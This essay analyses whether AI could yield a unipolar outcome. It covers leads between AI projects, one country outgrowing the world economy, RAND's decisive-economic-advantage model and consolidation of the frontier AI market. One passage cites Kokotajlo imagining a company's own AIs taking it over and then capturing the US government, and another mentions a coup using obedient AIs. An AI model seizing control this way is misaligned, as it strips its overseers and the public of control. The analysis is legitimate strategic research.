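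Epoch AI points out, however, that even a company that understood a rival's innovations at once might need three months to train a new model. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make as much progress in those three months as now takes 30. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that copying might not keep up. But followers would also have AI to help them, so assuming that copying would hardly speed up seems too strong.

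### Coalitions against the leader

Even if the leader kept its secrets, its rivals could form an alliance and share discoveries with one another but not with the leader. Trade has a similar effect without a formal alliance, since a country that refuses to sell its technology earns less and innovates more slowly.

Kokotajlo replied that a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trade embargo. He thought progress in AI depended more on a few very able people talking face to face than on the actions of millions of people, which an economy depends on. He also thought a large coalition would struggle to keep secrets from the leader, because somebody in it would leak or sell them.

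Christiano disagreed, giving more weight to computing power, energy and data as drivers of progress. The evidence since then mostly favours him. Epoch AI finds that labs spend most of their computing power on experiments, and concludes that computing power is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. A coalition that included the main chip-making countries could therefore hurt a leader badly without learning any of its secrets.

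Kokotajlo also replied that a successful coalition is itself a project, so one project could still gain a decisive advantage. That is true by definition, but it changes what the conclusion means, because a coalition of twenty governments might be able to defeat everyone else while its members continued to check one another's power. In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo said he expected alliances to produce two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, which would be a multipolar outcome.

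### The mistake about time

Readers attacked Kokotajlo's claim that a project could keep its lead, but as far as he could tell, none of them noticed what was wrong with it. His toy model showed that a lead in *ideas* could grow, and he had treated this as a lead in *clock time*.

Suppose project A has 110 ideas and project B has 100. If ideas grow by 10% a year, B will have 110 in a year, so it is one year behind. Now suppose a speed-up that both projects share makes their ideas double every year. A still has 10% more ideas than B, but B will have 110 in about 50 days. The general formula is

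clock-time lead = doubling time × log₂(A ÷ B)

When the doubling time falls, the clock-time lead shrinks in proportion, even if the follower does nothing in particular to catch up.

The result is different if every project hoards its ideas, because each then speeds up only through its own discoveries. Suppose a project's stock of ideas grows by 10% a year until it reaches 110, then doubles every year. A reaches 110 a year before B.

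| | Ideas of A and B if both speed up now | Ideas of A and B if each speeds up on reaching 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 110 and 100 | 110 and 100 |
| After one year | 220 and 200 | 220 and 110 |
| After two years | 440 and 400 | 440 and 220 |
| Clock-time lead after the speed-up | About 50 days | One year |

Kokotajlo's review compares the hoarding case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally.

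Kokotajlo thought a realistic leader might make 10% of its new ideas itself and take the other 90% from public research. Suppose A starts with 110 ideas and B with 100. Both gain 900 public ideas, while A makes 100 discoveries of its own and B makes 90, so A ends up with 1,110 ideas and B with 1,090. A's lead has doubled from 10 ideas to 20, but if the number of ideas now doubles every year, B is only about ten days behind.

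Kokotajlo had listed several forces that could lengthen a lead. A leader attracts talent and investment, gets more data because it has more users, and can lobby for regulations that hold back competitors. He had judged that the leader's advantage was more likely to grow than to shrink. After the correction, he thought these forces would have to be very strong to preserve a three-year lead through a soft takeoff. Doing so would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

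He still believed that a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads were common. But he told a reader that the main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for anyone to stay far ahead. In the review, he did not replace the 30% with a new estimate.

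### Does dominance depend on ideas or on time?

The correction may go too far if the lead a project *needs* also shrinks. A reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". He had assumed that dominance depended on the lead in time, but also that the time needed would fall as progress sped up. He thought a better model would use ideas directly. Historical data would support this model if they showed that the years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year.

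The answer depends on what the leader does with its ideas. If the ratio between A's ideas and B's decides who wins, a shared speed-up makes no difference. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year, so that a country 30 years ahead is about 1.8 times as advanced as its rivals. If the pace rises to 20% a year, a lead of a little over three years gives the same ratio, much as Kokotajlo assumed. But a project that was three years ahead at the old pace was only 6% more advanced, which is a lead of about four months at the new pace. To be 1.8 times as advanced, it still needs about ten times its lead, as it did before the speed-up.

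The speed-up helps the leader if the *number* of extra ideas matters, perhaps because each one is a secret weapon that works until a rival finds a defence against it. In the table above, A's surplus of ideas doubles every year even when both projects speed up together.

If the leader mainly needs *time*, a shared speed-up hurts it. A would have 50 days instead of a year to act before B had everything A has now. This applies in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of an attack, which compares the attacker's preparation time with the follower's lag. AI could also speed up the preparations, but probably by different amounts in different kinds of conflict. Preparing a cyberattack might speed up almost as much as research does, while building factories or moving an army would probably speed up less.

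Progress might also come in jumps. Another reader distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important ability. Different projects might find easy progress in different areas, so one could suddenly lead in hacking and another in robotics. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many abilities, these jumps may average out and leave the projects roughly equal. The reply is weaker if one ability, such as hacking, is enough to disable everyone else.

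### How long do leads last?

The premise that leads of 0.3 years (almost sixteen weeks) to 3 years are common looks doubtful for recent AI models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's capabilities index for roughly a year after March 2023. As of July 2026, the longest lead since then was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a typical model held it for about seven weeks.

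Seven weeks understates the companies' leads, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same developer. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led from 5 March 2026 until OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro passed it seven weeks later. No other developer's model in the table matched GPT-5.4 Pro until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, twelve weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. The scores of GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by less than half a point, and each is uncertain by several points, so the twelve weeks are approximate.

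A twelve-week lead is too short even for the fastest version of Kokotajlo's scenario, though companies could have longer leads with models they keep to themselves. If everyone shared a tenfold speed-up, a twelve-week lead would shrink to about eight days, and GPT-4's year as the leading model would shrink to about five weeks. A leader would need to do a large part of the new research itself to keep its lead from shrinking this way.

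### States, very large projects and small groups

A state is the most likely candidate for such a lead. In the discussion of the 2019 post, Christiano agreed that a major power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. He did not think this was plausible for a company. RAND has since modelled how a country's economic lead could reinforce itself.

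The size of the actor matters because Kokotajlo's 30-year figure came from great powers, which already controlled a large part of the world's resources. An AI project that spent a billion dollars a year in 2019 accounted for only about a hundred-thousandth of world output, and its spending would have had to double about 17 times to match that output. Kokotajlo replied that income was a bad measure of power, since Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico within three years of landing with a tiny force. Francisco Pizarro later did much the same in Peru. These conquests show that small groups can win, but not that a 30-year lead in technology would be enough for a small group to do so.

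Kokotajlo's review also suggests that a single company might do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasts several years. He thought this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, but gave no calculation to support it. Suppose the company keeps all its discoveries secret, everyone can use the other 70%, and its rivals have no secrets of their own. As new ideas come to outnumber old ones, the company ends up with about 1.4 times as many ideas as any rival. If ideas double every year, this is a lead of about six months.

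At 2% progress a year, a ratio of 1.4 would be an 18-year lead, more than half the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought a great power needed. The company would need to do about 45% of the research to get a 30-year lead. If its rivals hoarded discoveries too, its lead over them would be smaller. So a 30% share of the research is probably too low if 30 years is the right standard, but it would give the company a far bigger lead than a share of a few per cent.

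AI could make such a large share more likely, because companies with more computing power can run more AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. But a company that does most of its own research no longer depends much on shared progress, so the takeoff would be turning into a local one.

A small group may not need a technological lead over the whole world if it can take control of something much larger than itself. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying, activism and some underhand methods that AI had made more effective, usually after its own AIs had taken over the company. The number of competing companies would then be a poor guide to how many actors had power. In Rodriguez's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI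 2027*, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He said about ten "minds" would decide almost everything.

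## One country or bloc outgrowing the rest

A country could dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, examined this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Growth in AI and control are quite separate here, because one economy may outgrow the others even if every country gets the technology at the same time.

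### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have doubled roughly every 30 years. If two countries' economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one and would stay that way if both grew at the same rate.

Davidson expects advanced AI to change this. A country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers. These would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. A bigger economy could then grow faster in percentage terms as well as absolute terms. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

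His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. Output follows this path if the growth rate is *k* times current output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, *k* is 0.001 and time is in years. They begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year.

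| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

By year 15 the larger economy is growing at 60% a year and the smaller one at 10%. The equation makes the larger economy infinite before the end of year 17, so it can only describe a period before some limit slows growth.

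The smaller economy stays 8.3 years behind the larger one. This resembles the case in Kokotajlo's review where every project keeps its ideas to itself, and a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in everything else. In Davidson's example, which uses more familiar growth rates, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the larger economy is 128 times the size of the smaller one.

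The argument therefore works only if economies double every couple of years or faster. Using standard data on American industry, Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson thinks a doubling might take only weeks near the limits of technology.

It also needs increasing returns. If output grows by *kY*^α a year, α = 2 gives Davidson's equation and α = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. If α is below 1, the smaller economy grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio between them shrinks. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a similar point about a standard growth model, in which an exponent slightly below 1 eventually brings diminishing returns and one above 1 sends output towards infinity. It is hard to know whether the exponent would be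 above or below 1 in a fully automated economy. More researchers and robots would improve technology, which raises the exponent, but the Earth's land and minerals are limited, which lowers it. Growth might well speed up for a while and then slow, giving the leader a limited time to pull away.

### Trade and the 50% condition

The calculation above assumes that each country grows only from its own resources. Countries that trade share many of the things that make them grow, so Davidson argues that the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size. With starting outputs of 25 and 75 in the same equation, the American share would fall to about 1% after 13 years.

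A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Above that level it could keep its lead without trade, so it can insist on deals that preserve that lead. A country with 25% can't do this, because its share would shrink towards zero if the others refused its terms.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly pass 50% of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI made American output eight times as large relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%. The same increase would take China's share from about 20% to about 67%. These figures show how large the change would have to be, but they are weak evidence that it will happen, because Britain's rise took four centuries and it is easier to multiply a tiny share by eight than a large one.

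The United States and its allies may already have enough. Davidson's approximate figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. They add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada stayed out.

### The cost of doing without trade

No country makes everything it needs to grow. The chip industry depends on firms in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If the United States cut itself off suddenly, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

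Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but thinks a country might do it anyway. In his example, a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, and the leader still has more than half of what remains. The leader could also reduce its dependence gradually, which he finds more likely. If economies are doubling every year or even every week, the leader would soon make up the loss.

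The damage from a break depends greatly on when it happens. If both economies in the table fell to a third of their starting size, the larger one would need 45 years instead of 15 to reach an 86% share, because a smaller economy grows more slowly in this model. A break that came when output was already doubling every week would cause a much shorter delay. The losses might also be unequal. A country with 60% of world output would lose its majority if its output fell by more than a third while everyone else's stayed the same. This could happen if the others controlled a part of the chip supply chain that the leader could not quickly replace.

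### Diffusion as a brake

Davidson worries most about the objection that other countries could copy the leader. In the 20th century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. Followers would have many ways to copy AI and the products it helped to design. They could distil AI models, take apart imported robots and learn from public announcements like the one OpenAI made about o1, which Davidson thinks made similar systems much easier to build.

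To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. A sale benefits the buyer and the seller, but other firms in the buyer's country also learn from it how to make the product. The sale therefore increases the leader's output but reduces its future share of world output. In principle the leader could charge foreign countries for what they learned, but that would take very impressive coordination. Many Americans would also object to excluding other democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves.

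Davidson sees two main ways a country might make the effort anyway. A small group could stage a coup and use obedient AIs to control trade. Or the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries together by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead in AI. Davidson considers the American-led bloc the most likely version, but he is unsure whether even a determined effort would succeed.

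By default he expects a lot of diffusion, mainly because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, rather than because of spying. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in existing German factories. The robots would then be in Germany, and so would most of the robots they built. If several AI companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the profits. A single company could charge monopoly prices and perhaps buy up the factories over time. Either way, the German government could tax production on its own territory, unless it had lost the power to do so.

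As with copied AI models, the spread of technology can stop a leader from pulling further ahead only if copying speeds up along with growth. If a follower is one year behind, the leader's output is twice the follower's when output doubles every year, but 4,096 times the follower's when it doubles every month. Even with instant access to ideas, the follower would still lag because it would have to build factories, which could take longer than understanding the designs.

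Early data on adoption show AI spreading quickly but unevenly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared each country's share of Claude use with its population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and Canada 2.9 times, while India's figure was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. The report warns that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up, much as living standards diverged widely when electricity and the internal combustion engine spread. This pattern points more to rich countries outgrowing poor ones than to one country outgrowing the rest, since Singapore and Canada did not build Claude but their companies could buy access to it. The data cover a single company's product, and use is only a rough guide to how much a country's economy gains.

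### Could the winning bloc stay together?

A coalition that outgrows everyone else may set a bad precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expect this might prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing the others.

Davidson gives several reasons why the objection might fail. Members might take the risk, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could use against the rest. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons the most convincing.

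The point about government applies only to a country, but his most likely winner is a group of allies. On his figures, the United States would have just under half of the allied bloc's output. Together with Australia, it would have a majority and could, in theory, start excluding the other members. Shared democratic values might well prevent this. If they did, the bloc's dominance would not create a unipolar outcome unless the members formed a common government or one of them came to control the rest, as with the coalitions that Kokotajlo discussed.

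### Resources in space

A large lead could fade if technology reached its limits and the followers caught up. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country had 90% of world output when space industry became practical, and took 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have nine times as many resources as all the other countries together after they matched its technology.

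This makes an existing lead permanent but does not create one. Space would create a lead only if a country with, say, 60% of world output took much more than 60% of the resources there. Davidson leaves open whether it could. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist, although the leader might be able to reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a large first-mover advantage. It considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The collectors would power machines that mine asteroids and build more collectors. After four years, the first country would have about 80 times its initial collecting area, so a rival starting then would have to invest $40 billion to match the first country's initial $500 million. The post also suggests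 that the leader could pass off its early work as ordinary asteroid mining, though it gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and then only briefly.

A large state could afford $40 billion, but the post points out that building and launching so much equipment might take too long. One commenter replied that no state with the technology would wait even a year to start, because it would lose so much by delaying. Davidson asked in the same discussion whether space gives the first mover any advantage besides accelerating growth, which could also happen on Earth. He guessed that growth on Earth might already have decided the contest. A 2026 podcast episode from Forethought suggests some advantages specific to space, such as scarce orbital slots and not having to launch as much material from Earth.

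### A single company

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the world. The company would have to monopolise frontier AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's useful cognitive labour. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up.

The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so the company could not just buy it. Davidson supposes the company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. If the machines double every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion of them. If they double once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period immediately after human-level AI, the company needs almost nine years to reach $400 trillion.

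He later decided that his analysis had started from too early a point. The company would be using the much better AI that exists after an intelligence explosion in software, and that AI could design machines that multiply faster. He still thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, partly because its government would have strong reasons to intervene. But it is easier for a company than for a country to refuse any sale that would help its rivals catch up.

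### RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, addresses the same question with a model of two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and remains under its operators' control.

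It follows three gaps between the blocs:

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, or how good each bloc's AI is | Experience from using AI widely, and possibly AI that improves AI | Copying by the follower |
| Deployment, or how much work AI does in each economy | Better technology | Adoption by the follower, and a shortage of hardware |
| Hardware, or how many AI systems each bloc can run | Reinvested income | The follower's own construction |

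The leader also gets a temporary head start in all three. Once it has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* change each year by

change in *x* = λx·*x* + β·*z*

change in *z* = ρ·*x* + λz·*z*

The gaps are in logarithms, so zero means the blocs are equal. β is how strongly deployment improves technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases deployment. λx and λz are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. For example, a λx of −0.14 means copying would halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive λx means a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion.

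A positive λx is enough to make the lead grow, given the values Sytsma considers for everything else. If λx and λz are both negative, the lead still grows by itself when

βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The loop is much stronger than those forces (0.81 against 0.04), although each gap would close quickly without it. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The loop is then weaker (0.005 against about 0.06), so the lead fades.

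A shortage of hardware weakens this loop but can create another. The richer bloc buys more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it, which makes it richer. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware and λh is how fast the hardware gap would otherwise close. Suppose β is 0.5, and λx and λh are both −0.1. If μ is 0.01, the lead fades, but if μ is 0.05, it grows. On Sytsma's scale, these values correspond to spending roughly 1% and 5% of national output on AI infrastructure. The difference between a temporary lead and a lasting one could therefore come from investment, with no change in how fast ideas spread.

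For this reason, a follower with access to good models may still fall behind. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that DeepSeek narrowed the gap in AI capability without necessarily narrowing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. He adds that China is good at large-scale deployment and construction, so it might gain an economic advantage without having the best models. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether a country could lose the race to human-level AI and still become industrially dominant. If so, the country that becomes dominant might not be the one with the best AI project.

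### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most of the values at random from wide ranges. He varied the head start from three months to two years and tried both fast and slow investment. In about 20 to 24% of runs, the lead shrank. In 39 to 62%, depending on the settings, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's:

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
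|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years. So a lead can meet the model's mathematical test for a decisive economic advantage and still be modest for a long time.

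Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. Almost all of the other 4% came from reinvestment in hardware. The loop between technology and deployment produced only two of these runs by itself, because hardware usually ran short as deployment grew. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of "full-stack denial", a policy that slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, kept the gap below 100-fold in 11.5% of the extreme runs with an explosion and in 92.8% of those without. A policy to limit the spread of the leader's AI to other markets did much worse, at 0.8% and 19.3%. Acting earlier helped, especially in runs with an explosion, where strong denial then worked in about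 a quarter of cases.

The contrast results partly from how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so in most runs with an explosion the policy could not have stopped it. The 92.8% also comes from only about 80 runs. It is also unclear whether a real follower could carry out such a policy. In late 2026, the United States was restricting China's access to chips while leading in AI. A country that is behind may have no comparable control over the leader's supplies.

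### What the percentages depend on

The shares of runs depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for λx. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and about 62% of that range is positive, so the lead was bound to grow in roughly that share of runs. The shares are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have included an explosion, and 1,942 of these (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (between 5% and 6%). Someone who accepted the rest of the model would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time if they gave an explosion a 10% chance, and about 70% of the time if they gave it a 90% chance. Decisive outcomes were rare in Sytsma's runs without an explosion, although he concludes that such outcomes do not require exceptional assumptions.

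The top of the range for λx is also partly guesswork. To calculate it, Sytsma assumed that only the leader had automated its AI research, that this made software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the speed-up remained as a lasting gap after others had copied what they could. At the highest head-start settings, the leader gains a roughly sevenfold advantage in both technology and deployment within two years. In the fast-investment version, this makes its income about 55 times the follower's before any feedback.

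The model has no labs, and λx describes a whole bloc, so the 96% is not evidence that economic dominance requires a local takeoff in one lab. λx could be positive even if ten equally able companies were improving their AI together and sharing the results within the bloc.

The model also has only two blocs, so it leaves out third countries that could change sides. They matter because, as Davidson argues about trade, a country with a quarter of world output loses if everyone else trades together. Third countries might sell hardware to the follower, or buy AI from both blocs. Sytsma also notes that copying might speed up as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy. The lead would then stop growing at some point, though perhaps only once it was very large.

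The gap is in income per person, so a country's share of world output also depends on its population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If its income per person were 100 times the rest of the world's, it would produce about 80% of world output. A much smaller country with the same advantage might not pass Davidson's 50% mark.

### From a larger economy to control

Neither a 90% share of world output nor a 100-fold income gap is by itself a unipolar outcome. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can coerce anyone, and Davidson leaves military intervention out of the analysis. A follower that could see itself falling behind might attack before the gap became too large. Mutual sabotage proposals depend on this possibility.

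The usual argument that wealth brings control is that a much richer country could build much better weapons. The notes to Forethought's podcast suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years matches both Kokotajlo's standard and the historical doubling time of output. But output also depends on population. The American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings, yet the United States is not 90 years ahead of Britain in technology. A lead in output can be converted into years of technological lead only if the leader is richer because its technology is better, as it would be in Sytsma's model.

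Nuclear weapons weaken the link further. The American economy is already more than ten times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, yet the United States cannot dictate terms to Russia. An economy a thousand times as large might be able to build defences that make Russia's missiles useless. Until then, the world could have one dominant economy and several governments that nobody dared to attack.

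## Consolidation of the frontier AI market

A single AI company could end up with the whole market without pulling far ahead in capability. Its rivals might run out of money, sell themselves to it or lose access to chips. Power would then become concentrated without conflict between countries, even though several companies had progressed together. But dominating a market does not necessarily give a company the power to govern.

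### Why the number of companies might shrink

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) saw a growing tendency toward natural monopoly among developers of large general-purpose AI models. Training such a model costs a great deal upfront, adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and answering each additional question costs very little. A company with more customers can therefore spread the cost of training over more sales.

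Korinek and Vipra cited estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such costs had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. At that rate, a single training run would cost $1 trillion by about 2031. They expected growth to slow before training took up a large part of the economy.

The market can still support several companies if it grows as fast as the cost of competing in it. A rough formula for the number that can survive is

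n = mR ÷ F

where *R* is the market's yearly revenue, *m* is the share left after running costs, and *F* is what each company must spend a year to stay at the frontier. With revenue of $200 billion, a margin of one half and a yearly cost of $20 billion, there is room for five companies. If the cost triples while revenue only doubles, there is room for three. If revenue quadruples, there is room for six.

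*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, extrapolated from recent sales, at $105 billion in August 2026. That was 3.5 times the figure at the start of the year. Their revenue had already grown more than fourfold in 2025 and threefold in 2024. If training costs have only kept tripling, the market has room for at least as many companies as it had in 2024.

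If two models are interchangeable, each company gains by undercutting the other until prices barely cover running costs, and then neither recovers what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was already close to this in 2024. They compared it with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. A close race is therefore weak evidence against a later monopoly, because close competition uses up the weaker companies' money.

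Models now often do much better if they spend longer on a task, a change since 2024 that works against natural monopoly. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 35 points at its lowest effort setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. These are customers' prices rather than the developer's costs, but they suggest that running a model at its best is no longer cheap. A company gains less from having more customers than its rivals when running models makes up a larger share of its costs.

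### Data, chips and money

A company with more users also gets more data, which may improve its model and attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes this loop with a ratio, η ÷ μ_D. Roughly, η is how strongly data improves the model, and μ_D is how fast the data loses its value. When the ratio is above a certain threshold, the market tips towards monopoly. The paper argues that AI is crossing this threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and on synthetic data, which AI models generate. This is doubtful for synthetic data, because producing it depends more on computing power than on customers. Korinek and Vipra also thought that user data was not the main source of better models. They cited work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging company can benefit more from extra data than the leader if each extra piece is worth sufficiently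 less than the last.

They took more seriously the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but a strong enough loop would make the takeoff local.

Chips are a clearer advantage. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American telecoms regulator, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power. The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win because AI increases demand for their cloud services. They can profit from renting out data centres even if their own models do badly. Chips also attract researchers, who want to work where they can run large experiments.

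The largest technology companies can pay for frontier AI development out of profits from other businesses. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Amazon's figure is more than four times OpenAI's annual revenue. Independent labs depend on investors, who may become unwilling to keep waiting for a return.

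Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant AI companies could absorb their rivals, as happened in the American railway industry. Fortune (2026) describes three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896, with spending in the early 1870s reaching nearly 5% of national output. According to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

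A crash is probably the most plausible route to a much more concentrated market, because it would leave the data centres standing and make them cheap for anyone who still had cash. But the railways took about thirty years to consolidate into seven groups, which was still far from a monopoly.

Companies can also combine without a crash, and sometimes without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. SpaceX went further by absorbing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. It also bought the coding tool Cursor, which it had renamed Grok Build by December, according to DevOps.com. Cursor used to let programmers choose among several developers' models, but an owner with its own model has a reason to favour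 that one.

### What keeps several companies in business

Early leads in this market have not lasted. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's technology accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including Microsoft products that used it. Within a year, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025. You and Bye report that it reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion.

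Part of the reason is that business customers can use several suppliers and move work between them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a business that gets better at adapting one developer's model as it uses it. The business is tied to that developer if this experience is useless with other models, but the developer finds it harder to keep the customer if the experience carries over. Common technical standards would therefore help competition.

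Cheap open-weight models limit what a monopolist could charge. Suppose an open-weight model costs $1 to run and does a job worth $10 to the customer, while the leading model does it well enough to be worth $15. The customer gains $9 by using the open-weight model, so they should pay no more than $6 for the leading model, even if it has no other competitor.

Open models limit prices less where they are much worse than the leading models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis found that the best model with released weights was 26 points behind the leader on its index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 12 points behind, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. On the previous version of the index, the gap to the best open model, counting Kimi, had been 3 points. The new version uses harder tests, so the wider gap suggests that open models constrain prices more for routine work than for the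 most difficult tasks, not that they had suddenly fallen behind.

Suppliers have reasons to keep several labs in business. If only one lab were left, it could dictate prices to Nvidia. By 2024 Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral, and Alphabet had invested in Anthropic despite owning a competing lab. Such investments also give the investors influence over the labs. Labs may object to sharing their backers, as OpenAI did in October 2024 when it insisted that new investors not fund its rivals.

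*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that models will become a near-commodity from multiple providers, and that users will capture most of the value. It compares the result to the electricity grid. That comparison is awkward because power stations may compete, but one regulated company usually owns the wires in each area. AI could develop the same way, with many competing models running on a few companies' data centres.

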